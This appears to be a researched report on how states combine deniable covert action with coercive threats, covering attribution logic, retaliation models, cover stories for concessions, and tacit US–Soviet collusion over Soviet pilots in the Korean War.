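# Deniability and Coercive Signaling in Gray-Zone Operations

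## What a threat must communicate and what a covert operator hides

Gray-zone operations are hostile acts between states that fall short of what governments would normally treat as war. The term covers sabotage, cyber attacks, undeclared trade restrictions and raids by soldiers whom no government claims. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), which contains the definition US intelligence agencies now use, adds that such acts break international norms or exploit the lack of them. Some of these operations achieve their purpose by causing damage. Others are coercive, meaning the attacker hopes the victim will change its policy to make the harm stop, but will not admit to causing it.

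In the mid-1960s, Indonesia was sending armed men into the new federation of Malaysia, which Britain was defending. British special forces responded with deniable raids across the border in Borneo, meant to discourage further incursions. The raids failed as a signal, which Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, blame on poor communication within the Indonesian army. In Yemen, where Britain was running a similar secret war against Egyptian interests, President Nasser of Egypt knew about the operation and sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card.

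A coercer needs its target to know who is doing the harm and what would end it. A covert operator keeps its role unacknowledged, usually in the hope that nobody will feel obliged to retaliate. How far one state can do both at once depends on what a threat must communicate and what a denial conceals.

### The parts of a coercive message

Most work on coercion starts from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force must be used to overcome an opponent's strength, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because people yield to avoid further damage. Coercion uses the power to hurt, by threatening or inflicting harm, to change what another actor does.

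Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to keep the target from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term in *The Art of Commitment*, aims to make the target stop something or do something new. The deterring side can set up its threat, such as a minefield, and wait for the other side to decide whether to act. The compelling side has to move first, and often has to keep hurting the target until it gives way. It also has to set a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. And it has to explain how much it wants, since "go back," unlike "stop where you are," leaves open how far. Schelling put threats to make an opponent stop something already under way, such as harassment or subversion, closer to compellence than to deterrence. Much gray-zone coercion has that aim, so it starts with the harder of the two tasks.

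One of Schelling's cases shows a complete message. In 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the threat worked. De Gaulle knew who was making the threat, what he had to do, and what he would lose by refusing. He had good reason to believe the threat because his army depended entirely on those supplies and Truman could withhold them without firing a shot. He could also infer that the supplies would resume once his troops left.

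That last element is the assurance, the promise that the harm will stop, or not come, if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the listener also understands that he will live if he stands still. In deterrence, the assurance needs little further proof, because every day on which the target holds back and nothing happens confirms it. A state trying to compel action, by contrast, has to make a promise about its future conduct, including a promise not to make a second demand after the target has met the first.

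Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that coercion most often fails over assurance. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. One of his examples is the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers linked to North Korea encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The demand and the harm were clear, but victims had no reason to think that paying would get their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some presumably had backups or no easy way to pay, so the missing assurance may not fully explain why so few paid.

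Anonymity makes the problem worse. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that an assurance's credibility depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A state that denies an attack cannot easily promise in its own name to end it, or earn a reputation for restraint from having ended the last one. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy openly pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. Pauly sides with a minority of scholars who think this pledge mattered more than the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. Either way, Kennedy could not have given the pledge while denying that the United States was threatening Cuba.

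### Why a target would believe it

A government that does not intend to act can issue the same threat as one that does. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat credible. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a commitment and then abandoning it.

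Suppose the target has defied a threat. The coercer can now fight, which is worth *w* to it (a negative number if the losses from war would exceed the value of the stake), or back down, which is worth 0. If it has already spent *m* on mobilization, fighting yields *w* − *m* and backing down yields −*m*. The *m* cancels, so the spending does not affect the choice. It was informative only because a government that cared little about the dispute would not have spent the money. If the coercer would instead incur an audience cost *a* for retreating, fighting yields *w* and backing down yields −*a*. A government whose *w* is negative but greater than −*a* would otherwise have backed down, but now prefers to fight.

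Publicity matters mainly for audience costs, which require an audience that heard the commitment and can punish its abandonment. A sunk cost can impress a target that learns of it through its own spies. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) applied this to American efforts to stop Russian meddling in the 2020 elections. Officials told the Washington Post and other outlets that they were developing information-warfare tactics against senior Russian leaders. Because they had said so publicly, the administration could not quietly drop the idea without losing credibility at home and abroad.

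In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. By that reasoning, a state that coerces covertly gives up the better of its two tools. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, however. Slantchev, another political scientist, argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, disputes that states tie their hands at all. He argues that Cold War governments kept their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. If he is right, open threats are less binding than Fearon's model implies, and a covert coercer gives up less by avoiding them.

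Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that secret action can also be credible in its own right, and that leaders have used it to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. They attribute this credibility to the resources a covert operation uses up, the risk that the other side will escalate in response, and the political danger to a leader who acts against domestic opposition.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found this persuasive but noted that covert action involves less of all three than open intervention would, so a target might just as well conclude that the sponsor is not very committed. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War against 6 overt ones, and in most of the covert cases the stakes were too low to justify an invasion. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that a target who knows open force has been ruled out will compare the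 covert operation with doing nothing. That seems right for Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe, where an American invasion could have started a world war. It is less convincing for Guatemala in 1954, where Washington could have invaded but chose the cheaper course.

### Acts that need no message

Many hostile acts work without the victim understanding them. Espionage, the secret collection of another state's information, usually works best when the victim never finds out. Sabotage, deliberate damage to infrastructure or defense material, sets back a factory or weapons program regardless of what its owner thinks caused the damage. A fait accompli changes the situation and leaves the other side to accept it or escalate. Schelling described a gradual version, salami tactics, in which the intruder starts on a scale too small to provoke a response and expands in steps that are also too small to provoke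 one.

Unlike sabotage or punishment, coercion requires a decision by the target. The same explosion can be coercion or sabotage, so the two are easy to confuse. Official vocabulary does not help much, since the National Intelligence Council counts punishment for past behavior as coercion even when the punisher wants nothing further. This report uses the narrower sense. An unclaimed attack with no discernible demand may be a coercive message that nobody could understand, or sabotage that did exactly what its sponsor wanted.

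One act can also be brute force against one state and a signal to others. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and did not admit it. Against Syria this was brute force, since it destroyed the reactor and left nothing to negotiate. According to Cormac and Aldrich, the bombing also demonstrated resolve to other would-be nuclear states, above all Iran. The demonstration depended on Israel's denials being implausible.

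### Apparent and acknowledged

That kind of denial does not fit the traditional idea of covert action. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as those in which American responsibility would not be evident to outsiders and could be plausibly denied if the operations were discovered. The current statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, describes a role that "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly."

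Cormac and Aldrich object that this wording conflates whether a sponsor's role is apparent with whether it is acknowledged. A role is apparent if others can see it or work it out. Attribution is the process of working it out and sometimes announcing the result, while acknowledgement is the sponsor's own admission. Cormac and Aldrich mostly discuss unacknowledged operations. Including acknowledged ones gives four combinations, since the sponsor's role in either kind may or may not be apparent.

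| | Role apparent to others | Role not apparent to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor acknowledges it** | Open action: the US naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 | Voluntary disclosure: US cyber operations against Iran in 2019, which officials revealed |
| **Sponsor does not acknowledge it** | Implausible deniability: Russian soldiers in Crimea in 2014 | Plausible deniability: the SolarWinds computer intrusion, before its discovery |

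An operation can move from one category to another over time. *Crisis of Secrecy* (De Buchet, 2025) recounts how President Putin insisted that the "little green men" in Crimea were local self-defense units, which few people abroad believed, and then admitted a year later that they were Russian. Russia's SolarWinds operation stayed hidden for months. We can identify an operation as plausibly deniable only after it has lost that deniability, so the known record probably understates how often denial works.

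The lower left cell matters most for coercion. Cormac and Aldrich argue that many operations usually described as plausibly deniable belonged there all along, and that some officials knew it. A British government committee in 1964 distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove British involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be decent evidence of official involvement but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. A US statute of 2022, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, goes further by defining a "deniable adversary operation" as one that the adversary intends the United States to detect and attribute, and intends to deny in order to limit the response. The National Intelligence Council's lexicon, written to satisfy the same statute, confusingly gives "deniable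 operation" as another name for a covert one, which hides its sponsor or permits plausible denial.

Cormac and Aldrich argue that governments deny covert operations everyone knows about mainly because the pretense leaves both sides room not to escalate. During the Cold War, rivals sometimes helped each other keep up the pretense, a practice called tacit collusion. Cormac and Aldrich also see risks, since rumor and ambiguity make covert action less precise and can raise general tension over time.

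### Which audience has to know what

An unclaimed attack reaches several audiences, and they do not all need to know the same things. The leaders of the target state matter most. They have to make the concession, so they need the whole message, from the identity of the coercer to the assurance. The raids on Indonesia apparently failed to convey all of this to the country's leaders.

Harm to the target's public may put pressure on its government, but public anger may also make concessions impossible. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in a 2026 playbook on gray-zone attacks that the main targets abroad are often energy companies, logistics networks and private citizens of US allies. Such targets may feel the harm well before their government has decided what to say about it.

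A coercer can tie its hands by making a threat openly, because its own public would punish it for backing down. It loses this source of credibility if it hides the operation from that public. Leaders have other reasons for secrecy, such as allowing a president to deny personal knowledge if things go wrong. They sometimes misjudge how the public will react to a failure. Cormac and Aldrich report that Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating reached 82 percent after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. They explain that the fiasco made him look like a man of action.

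Allies and neutral states can impose sanctions, condemn the attacker or join the other side, and they find it harder to do nothing once the attacker openly admits responsibility. The threat can also be meant for them, as it was for Iran in 2007.

A coercer can coerce a target and still deny its role only if the target's leaders learn enough to comply while other audiences stay ignorant, or at least free to act as if they were. It can in principle convey its identity, its demand and the harm it threatens to a few leaders through private channels. Credibility and assurance are harder to convey privately because they normally depend on witnesses who would notice if the coercer backed down, or if it kept punishing a target that had already complied.

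## How demands and concessions reveal the coercer

A state that attacks anonymously can disguise its servers, agents and the origin of its weapons more easily than its motives. If it demands something, the target will ask who would want it, and if the target concedes, other governments may wonder why.

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) contends that such coercion "requires attribution to be effective." *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) explains that targets often infer the demand from the attacker's identity. An unclaimed attack would seem to be aimed at one concession if the target suspected Russia and another if it suspected Iran.

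Borghard and Lonergan allow the coercer to leave its threat unstated, since the target can infer it from what it knows about other states' capabilities, interests and behavior. The attribution they require can therefore rest on political as well as forensic evidence.

### Punishing an interest instead of a name

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, reasons from the demand back to the attacker. He is answering a common worry about deterrence, that a victim cannot threaten to retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. He argues that retaliation works by damaging things the attacker values, and that an attacker that wants to change the victim's behavior has to reveal some of what it values, because it would not get the change if it hid it completely. The victim can threaten those interests even if it never learns who the attacker is.

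His simplest example is a cyberattack on Russia by an unidentified NATO member. Russia would not need to know which member did it, because damaging something they all value would hurt the culprit along with the rest.

Demands reveal the coercer best when they are clear, but many attacks come without a clear demand. Karasev, a researcher at Moscow State University, notes in a commentary on a RAND study of cyber coercion that cyber operations may not clearly signal a threat or the behavior expected. A target needs to know either the attacker or the demand to infer the other, but it usually has some clues. Unclaimed attacks tend to happen during well-known disputes, and as Pischedda and colleagues point out, the list of actors with both the motive and the means is often short.

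Blagden's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and came to light in 2010. Iran did not need advanced forensics to suspect Israel, the United States or one of their allies. All of them cared about the security of America's Middle Eastern allies, which Iran could threaten. Iran seems to have retaliated broadly, using Hezbollah and Hamas against Israel and launching cyberattacks in 2012 against American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco.

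Stuxnet supports his argument less well than this suggests. It was sabotage without a demand, as Blagden concedes, though he thinks its sponsors later used the damage coercively. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky 2020), it also ran for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. Iran could not ask who benefited from an attack until it knew there had been one, and European security researchers found the software.

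States that share one interest may also differ on others. Blagden imagines a case in which Saudi Arabia was behind Stuxnet and Iran punished only Israel, which might have left the Saudis quite satisfied. He suggests that the victim could rank the interests an attack seems to advance and punish the most likely first, or punish all of them if it is strong enough.

Punishing every suspected state means hurting some that did nothing. Blagden accepts that this is unjust and can create new enemies, but thinks a powerful state might find it worthwhile if the stakes were high enough. An attacker can expect that the victim will not want to do this after a minor attack, and gray-zone attackers mostly take care to keep their attacks minor. Blagden's argument is therefore more reassuring about a crippling attack on a power grid than about the harassment that makes up most of the gray zone.

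### The Gulf tanker attacks of 2019

On June 13, 2019, explosions damaged two oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the Norwegian-owned Front Altair and the Japanese-owned Kokuka Courageous. Nobody claimed responsibility. The United States had been tightening its restrictions on Iranian oil exports, and Iran had responded by threatening to close the Strait of Hormuz, the main outlet for the region's oil. Anyone who took the explosions for coercion could guess that the demand was to let Iran sell its oil.

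Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a demand should shift suspicion. The calculation multiplies each suspect's initial probability of guilt by the probability that this suspect, if guilty, would make the demand. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all suspects gives that suspect's updated probability of guilt.

Suppose investigators begin with three suspects. They assign a probability of 0.5 to Iran, 0.3 to a hostile state that wants Iran blamed, and 0.2 to an independent armed group. These numbers, and the others in the table, are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's actual guilt.

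| Suspect | Initial probability | Chance it would make this demand | Probability after the demand | Probability if the hostile state would make it as readily as Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Hostile state | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Armed group | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Iran's product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the three products sum to 0.49, so the demand raises the probability that Iran is the coercer from 0.5 to about 0.92. If the hostile state would also make the demand with probability 0.9, the sum rises to 0.73 and Iran's probability reaches only about 0.62. In that case the demand nearly rules out the armed group, but the odds between Iran and the hostile state stay at 5 to 3.

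In the last column, the two leading suspects have a combined probability of 0.99. If both wanted Iranian oil to flow, Washington could follow Blagden's advice and tighten the restrictions, which would almost certainly hurt the culprit. But if the hostile state had made the demand only to frame Iran, tighter restrictions would give it what it wanted. Because the probabilities are the same in both cases, Blagden's method also requires a judgment about whether each suspect actually holds the interest that the attack appears to serve.

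Blagden argues that a state wrongly accused after such a false-flag operation can respond by repudiating the gains. Giving up something valuable is a costly signal of innocence, and once the victim believes the signal, it can move on to the next suspect. Both states might then turn on the framer that had tried to set them against each other. This would have been a lot to ask of Iran in 2019, because it would have had to renounce relief from restrictions it openly opposed for its own reasons. The better known a state's demands are, the easier it is to frame and the more it must give up to clear itself. Blagden also acknowledges that the accused needs time to make its case, which it may not get if each side fears losing the advantage of moving first.

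In practice, governments disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough to blame Iran. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran on the day of the tanker attacks, citing intelligence, the weapons used, the expertise required and similar recent attacks, as The Hill's *German official* reported. The US military then released a video that it said showed an Iranian patrol boat removing an unexploded mine from one of the tankers. Iran denied involvement, according to DW's *Tanker attacks in the Gulf* (2019). Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said the next day that the video was not enough for him to make a final assessment. Japan and Germany asked Washington for more concrete evidence, HuffPost reported.

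Saudi Arabia, Israel and Britain joined the United States in blaming Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. doubles down as more nations point fingers at Iran* (2019). Britain said it would make its own assessment but that its starting point was to believe its closest ally, according to statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Germany was doubtful at first, but on June 18 Chancellor Angela Merkel said there was "strong evidence" against Iran, as DW's *Germany* (2019) reported. Pischedda and colleagues use Germany as an example of an unconvinced third party, which fits the first few days better than the whole episode.

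They doubt that secret intelligence explains the disagreement, because Washington was trying hard to convince close allies and had every reason to share what it had. They suggest that targets attribute attacks more confidently partly out of anger. Another possibility, in the table's terms, is that Britain began with a higher figure for Iran. Governments can also agree on the probability but differ on how certain they must be before accusing anyone.

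### How sure a victim needs to be

Baliga and colleagues study that last question in a model with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it can choose not to. The defender then observes a signal, which represents everything it knows about the incident, including the systems hit, the servers used and the style of the code.

A defender can misread the signal in three ways. It may miss a real attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet, perceive an attack where none took place, or blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon discovered intrusions from Abu Dhabi into military networks, attributed them to Iraq, and sent a strike team. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

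Retaliating against suspect *i* gives the defender a benefit *y*, and costs it 1 if the suspect is innocent. Let *β* be the probability that *i* is guilty, given the signal. The expected payoff from retaliating is then *y* − (1 − *β*), so the defender retaliates only if

*y* > 1 − *β*.

The benefit of retaliating has to exceed the probability that the suspect is innocent. In the tanker example, a government that puts the probability of Iran's guilt at 0.92 should retaliate if its benefit is above 0.08. If it puts that probability at 0.62, the benefit has to be above 0.38. A government with a benefit of 0.25 would retaliate in the first case but not in the second. The two cases differ only in how readily another suspect would have made the same demand.

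This also helps locate the disagreement with Blagden, who has in mind a defender for which punishing the culprit is worth almost as much as the cost of punishing an innocent state. With *y* close to 1, slight suspicion is enough to justify retaliation, and the defender can reasonably hit several suspects at once. Baliga and colleagues note that if *y* is below one half, the defender will never retaliate against two suspects for the same attack, because it cannot think both more likely than not to be guilty. After most gray-zone incidents, *y* is probably well below one half, especially when retaliation could start a larger conflict.

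The attackers in the model gain from the attack itself and make no demands. But the signal includes everything the defender knows, so a demand can count as part of it. A coercer then looks easier to deter than a saboteur, other things equal, because it has to make a demand, which helps identify it.

An attacker weighs what it would gain against how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. That risk depends on the other attackers. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others attack more. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already notorious for hacking. The case fits their model, although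 it cannot show that Russia would have held back if North Korea had been less aggressive.

A defender therefore cannot deter its rivals one at a time. If the United States concentrates on Russia and China, as its 2018 defense strategy proposed, other states can attack more freely, and their attacks make Russian and Chinese ones harder to attribute.

Better attribution usually helps, but it can backfire. It helps when it reduces false alarms, or when the defender can correctly identify who is behind the attacks it newly detects. In one of the paper's examples of attribution backfiring, the attacker is North Korea. Suppose that three quarters of North Korean attacks produce an incident that appears to come from North Korean servers, that such incidents also appear a quarter of the time when North Korea has not attacked, and that the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that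 North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4.

American analysts then learn to recognize a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. The United States now always retaliates for those attacks. But an incident without the snippet looks less likely to be North Korea's work than it did before, so North Korea can attack more often before the United States becomes 50% sure that North Korea is behind such an incident. The probability of an attack rises to 1/3.

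In another example, Iran gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident that apparently Saudi attacks came from Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes Iran less sure that apparently Israeli attacks came from Israel. Iran ends up retaliating against neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

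A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy is tougher than the defender's natural response after some attacks, but may be milder when attribution is especially ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an essay by the same three researchers, recommends that the United States adopt such a policy, retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. A rival that understood the policy would have good reason to keep its attacks ambiguous. But if it wanted a concession, it would have to make sure the target could still recognize the demand.

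### The evidence in a concession

Even if the coercer manages this and no other evidence of pressure comes to light, the target's concession is itself evidence. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) study governments that want to hide a covert action from an audience that would punish them for it, such as voters, a legislature or foreign states. The audience knows what the government wanted and can reason backward to a possible covert action when the government gets it. Joseph and Malis call a success with no visible cause an "unexplained success."

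In another illustrative case, outsiders think there is a 0.3 chance that a state is secretly pressuring its neighbor. They put the probability of a concession at 0.5 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. If the neighbor concedes, their suspicion rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or 0.68, even though nobody has found direct evidence of pressure. If the neighbor refuses, their suspicion falls to 0.19, so in this example covert coercion is easier to deny when it fails.

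Suppose the state had also taken a public action that might have produced the concession, such as pressing its case at a regional summit. If outsiders think this would have worked on its own with probability 0.4, their suspicion after the concession is only 0.35, barely above where it began. Joseph and Malis call such a public action a cover story. My figure of 0.35 would be too low if the summit also made covert pressure more likely to succeed, as public action does in their model.

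 The 0.5 would then become 0.7, and suspicion would come out at 0.43.

The full model adds strategy on both sides. Some leaders are scrupulous and would never use covert action, and the audience wants to punish the ones who are not. The leader knows whether the public action is likely to work, but the audience does not. What an unscrupulous leader does depends on the chance that covert action will be exposed:

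- If exposure is likely, the leader avoids covert action.
- If the chance is moderate, the leader sometimes uses covert action, without a cover story.
- If exposure is unlikely, the leader sometimes combines covert action with a public action that would not be worth its cost except as cover.

A government needs a cover story most when it is least likely to get caught, because a lack of evidence is reassuring only if evidence would probably have surfaced. In the example above, if outsiders thought that covert pressure came to light 80 percent of the time, a concession with no exposure would leave their suspicion at 0.3, compared with 0.68 if they thought it never came to light.

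A cover story also has an early drawback, because the public action draws attention to the dispute and makes the audience more suspicious before the outcome is known. The cover story helps only if the covert action succeeds and stays hidden.

Joseph and Malis's main case is the June 1954 overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, for which the CIA had trained and armed 480 Guatemalans. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, warned beforehand that many Latin Americans would believe the United States was involved in any uprising, even one it had not sponsored. Yet the Eisenhower administration publicized its quarrel with Arbenz by putting an anticommunist resolution at the top of the agenda at a conference in Caracas and imposing a naval blockade after a freighter delivered Czechoslovak weapons to Guatemala.

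An American diplomat told a Guatemalan contact about the plans for Caracas, and wrote that he had meant to suggest Washington had no concrete plan to intervene. His record is good evidence of a cover story. The blockade is weaker evidence, since it could also keep weapons from Arbenz, and Wisner argued against delaying the coup to allow more public measures. The story seems to have convinced some observers. A historian who reviewed the affair two years later found little to implicate American officials in the plot, and gave part of the credit to American diplomacy.

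The coup removed Arbenz instead of extracting a concession from him. Australia's oil negotiation with East Timor comes closer to a concession, although Australia's secret advantage was espionage, not a threat. Australian intelligence bugged the offices of East Timor's negotiators, and in 2006 Australia obtained terms at the limit of what East Timor had privately decided it could accept. Such precision might have looked suspicious, but Australia attributed it to hard bargaining. It had hired expensive lawyers, and its negotiators had spent weeks arguing toward the final terms. A whistleblower revealed the bugging.

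A coercer's cover story has to convince outsiders, but not the target. The target's leaders know they gave in to private pressure, while everyone else sees a summit or a negotiation. The leaders may even prefer the public explanation, if yielding to diplomacy embarrasses them less than yielding to sabotage. The coercer needs to take some public measure and keep its demand modest enough that outsiders believe the measure could have secured the concession.

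Concealment also gets harder with repetition. If the neighbor in the example made a second unexplained concession, and outsiders suspected the same hidden campaign behind both, their suspicion would rise from 0.68 to 0.91. If each concession came with an equally good cover story, their suspicion would reach only 0.40.

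## Soviet pilots over Korea and secret arms for Angola and Afghanistan

A government can hide an operation from outsiders more easily if its adversary helps. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for more than two years. The US government found out and helped the Soviet Union keep the secret.

### The air war along the Yalu

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by October an American-led United Nations force had pushed its army back toward the Chinese border. Mao Zedong prepared to send Chinese troops, counting on air cover that Stalin had promised. Stalin then had second thoughts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He offered China more fighter planes and limited direct help.

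The help came within weeks. On November 2, Zakharov (1950), the Soviet military representative in Beijing, reported to Stalin in a *Ciphered telegram* that Soviet pilots in MiG-15 jets had shot down two F-82 fighters the day before.

The Soviet regiments flew from airfields in Manchuria, across the Yalu River from North Korea. Many came from the force that defended Moscow against American bombers, and in Korea they defended the North against American B-29s. They did this well enough that by the winter of 1951 the B-29s had switched to flying at night. About 70,000 Soviet air-defense troops served along the river during the war, many at radar stations and antiaircraft guns. According to Soviet accounts, these forces shot down about 1,200 American aircraft, but the US Air Force acknowledged losing only 139 in air combat.

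Moscow tried to disguise its involvement. The planes carried North Korean markings. The historian Zhang Xiaoming, quoted in The Washington Times (2003), writes that the pilots had to wear Chinese uniforms when they arrived in China, use Chinese pseudonyms and speak Chinese on the radio, though few managed to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead describes North Korean uniforms and radio messages in Korean, which the pilots read from a small tablet with the sounds written in Cyrillic. Practice may have varied between units. Pilots could not consult a phrase list during a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the rules. In the later years of the war, Soviet MiGs often flew with Soviet insignia.

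The limits on where the pilots could fly lasted longer. Moscow kept them over communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, because a live prisoner would have been much harder to explain away than a voice on the radio. A captured pilot was supposed to claim he was Chinese, of partly Soviet descent. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held territory after attacking a group of B-29s, and shot himself before anyone could capture him.

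### What Washington knew

By the end of March 1951, American eavesdroppers had heard pilots speaking excellent Russian to Soviet ground controllers. In July 1952, American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, which described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. Political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) reports that another intelligence review that month put the number of Soviet military personnel involved at 25,000 to 30,000. That estimate seems to have been very close, since the veterans' website Korean War Educator gives a peak strength of 26,000 for 1952.

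They also drew conclusions from how the Soviets were fighting. They thought Moscow believed it could commit more aircraft over North Korea and Manchuria, using its existing methods, without serious risk of a wider war. They doubted that Moscow believed the same about sending Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory. They concluded that the Kremlin was deliberately limiting its role and wanted to avoid a global war over Korea. They had roughly inferred, without any statement from Moscow, the limits that Soviet pilots were under orders to observe.

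Washington kept all of this secret. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department in the early 1950s, explained that if the government had disclosed the facts, the public would have demanded retaliation, "and we did not want war with the Soviets." Korean War Educator quotes him without giving a date. The remark sounds like a recollection, so it is better evidence of how an official remembered the decision than of how the administration reached it.

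An American reporter confirmed the Russian presence in 1951 and a general admitted it, but both governments went on denying it. In November 1952, MiGs from Vladivostok, in the Soviet Union, attacked three US Navy jets. The Navy pilots received medals for their part in what the official account called an "uncoordinated melee."

In April 1953 the UN Command offered a cash reward to any MiG pilot who defected. It broadcast the offer in Russian, though the Soviet Union jammed the broadcasts, and B-29s dropped leaflets on several Soviet regiments. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Soviet pilots stopped flying combat missions soon afterward. American officials were evidently willing to let Moscow know that they had recognized its pilots, as long as nobody had to accuse it publicly.

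### Carson's theory of tacit collusion

Carson defines collusion as detecting another government's secret intervention and neither publicizing nor confirming it. The colluding government has to keep its own evidence private and deny or ignore allegations from journalists and others. The collusion is usually tacit, since the two sides never have to discuss it.

Carson argues that a rival that discovers a covert operation stays silent because both governments fear a much larger war, which exposure would make more likely. The usual explanations of wartime secrecy do not account for this silence. Some scholars think states hide operations to surprise the enemy, and others think leaders hide them from an antiwar public. In either case, a rival that discovered the operation ought to expose it, to spoil the surprise or stir up the opposition.

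One reason for silence is pressure from domestic hawks. If Truman had announced that Russians were killing American airmen, he would have faced demands to retaliate, perhaps against the Manchurian airfields. Soviet leaders would then have had to answer an open attack on their forces. Carson thinks dictators feel this pressure too, from elites if not from voters. Silence lets leaders on both sides avoid a public confrontation in which they would be punished for restraint.

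Each side may also misjudge how far its rival intends to go. Intervening shows that a government cares about the outcome, and hiding the intervention shows that it would rather not fight openly. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes Carson's phrase for this, "moderate resolve and moderate restraint." The rival can show similar restraint by keeping quiet. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson adds that a government that publicizes a breach of a war's limits suggests to its rival that it cares little about them.

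Carson's earlier article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a "backstage." Rival powers can see each other there, but most of their audience cannot see them. They can act backstage to break the rules of a limited war without having to defend their actions, and the public still sees a limited war.

A simple inequality, which is not Carson's own, describes the choice facing the government that has found the secret. Let *g* be the value of the propaganda victory it would win by exposing its rival, *p* the amount by which exposure would raise the probability of a major war, and *L* the loss from such a war. Silence is the better choice if

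*p* × *L* > *g*.

If a world war would be a thousand times as bad as the propaganda victory would be good, silence was the better choice whenever exposing the Soviet pilots would raise the chance of war by more than 0.1 percentage points. Truman could therefore have had reason to keep quiet even if he thought a world war was unlikely.

The signaling half of the theory is harder to establish because restraint can look like incapacity. Zhang (2002), in *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War*, agrees that Stalin limited his help because he feared a direct confrontation. In February 1951 the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, said that he had asked for Soviet air cover as far south as the 38th parallel, the old border between the Koreas, and was refused.

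In March Stalin agreed to base two Soviet air divisions inside North Korea. Chinese troops spent the spring building airfields for them, and UN aircraft attacked the sites 72 times. By the time the Chinese finished the last airfield in late July, they had realized that the Soviet air force could not use the sites because they were too far from supporting airfields in China. American analysts saw Soviet fighters staying in the far north, but they would have seen much the same whether Stalin was holding the fighters back or had no usable bases farther south.

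Besides Korea, Carson's book covers the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Winter-Levy recounts that in Spain, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's secret involvement and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening the hawks in France and Britain. This is useful evidence because Germany's caution cannot be attributed to a peaceful temperament on Hitler's part.

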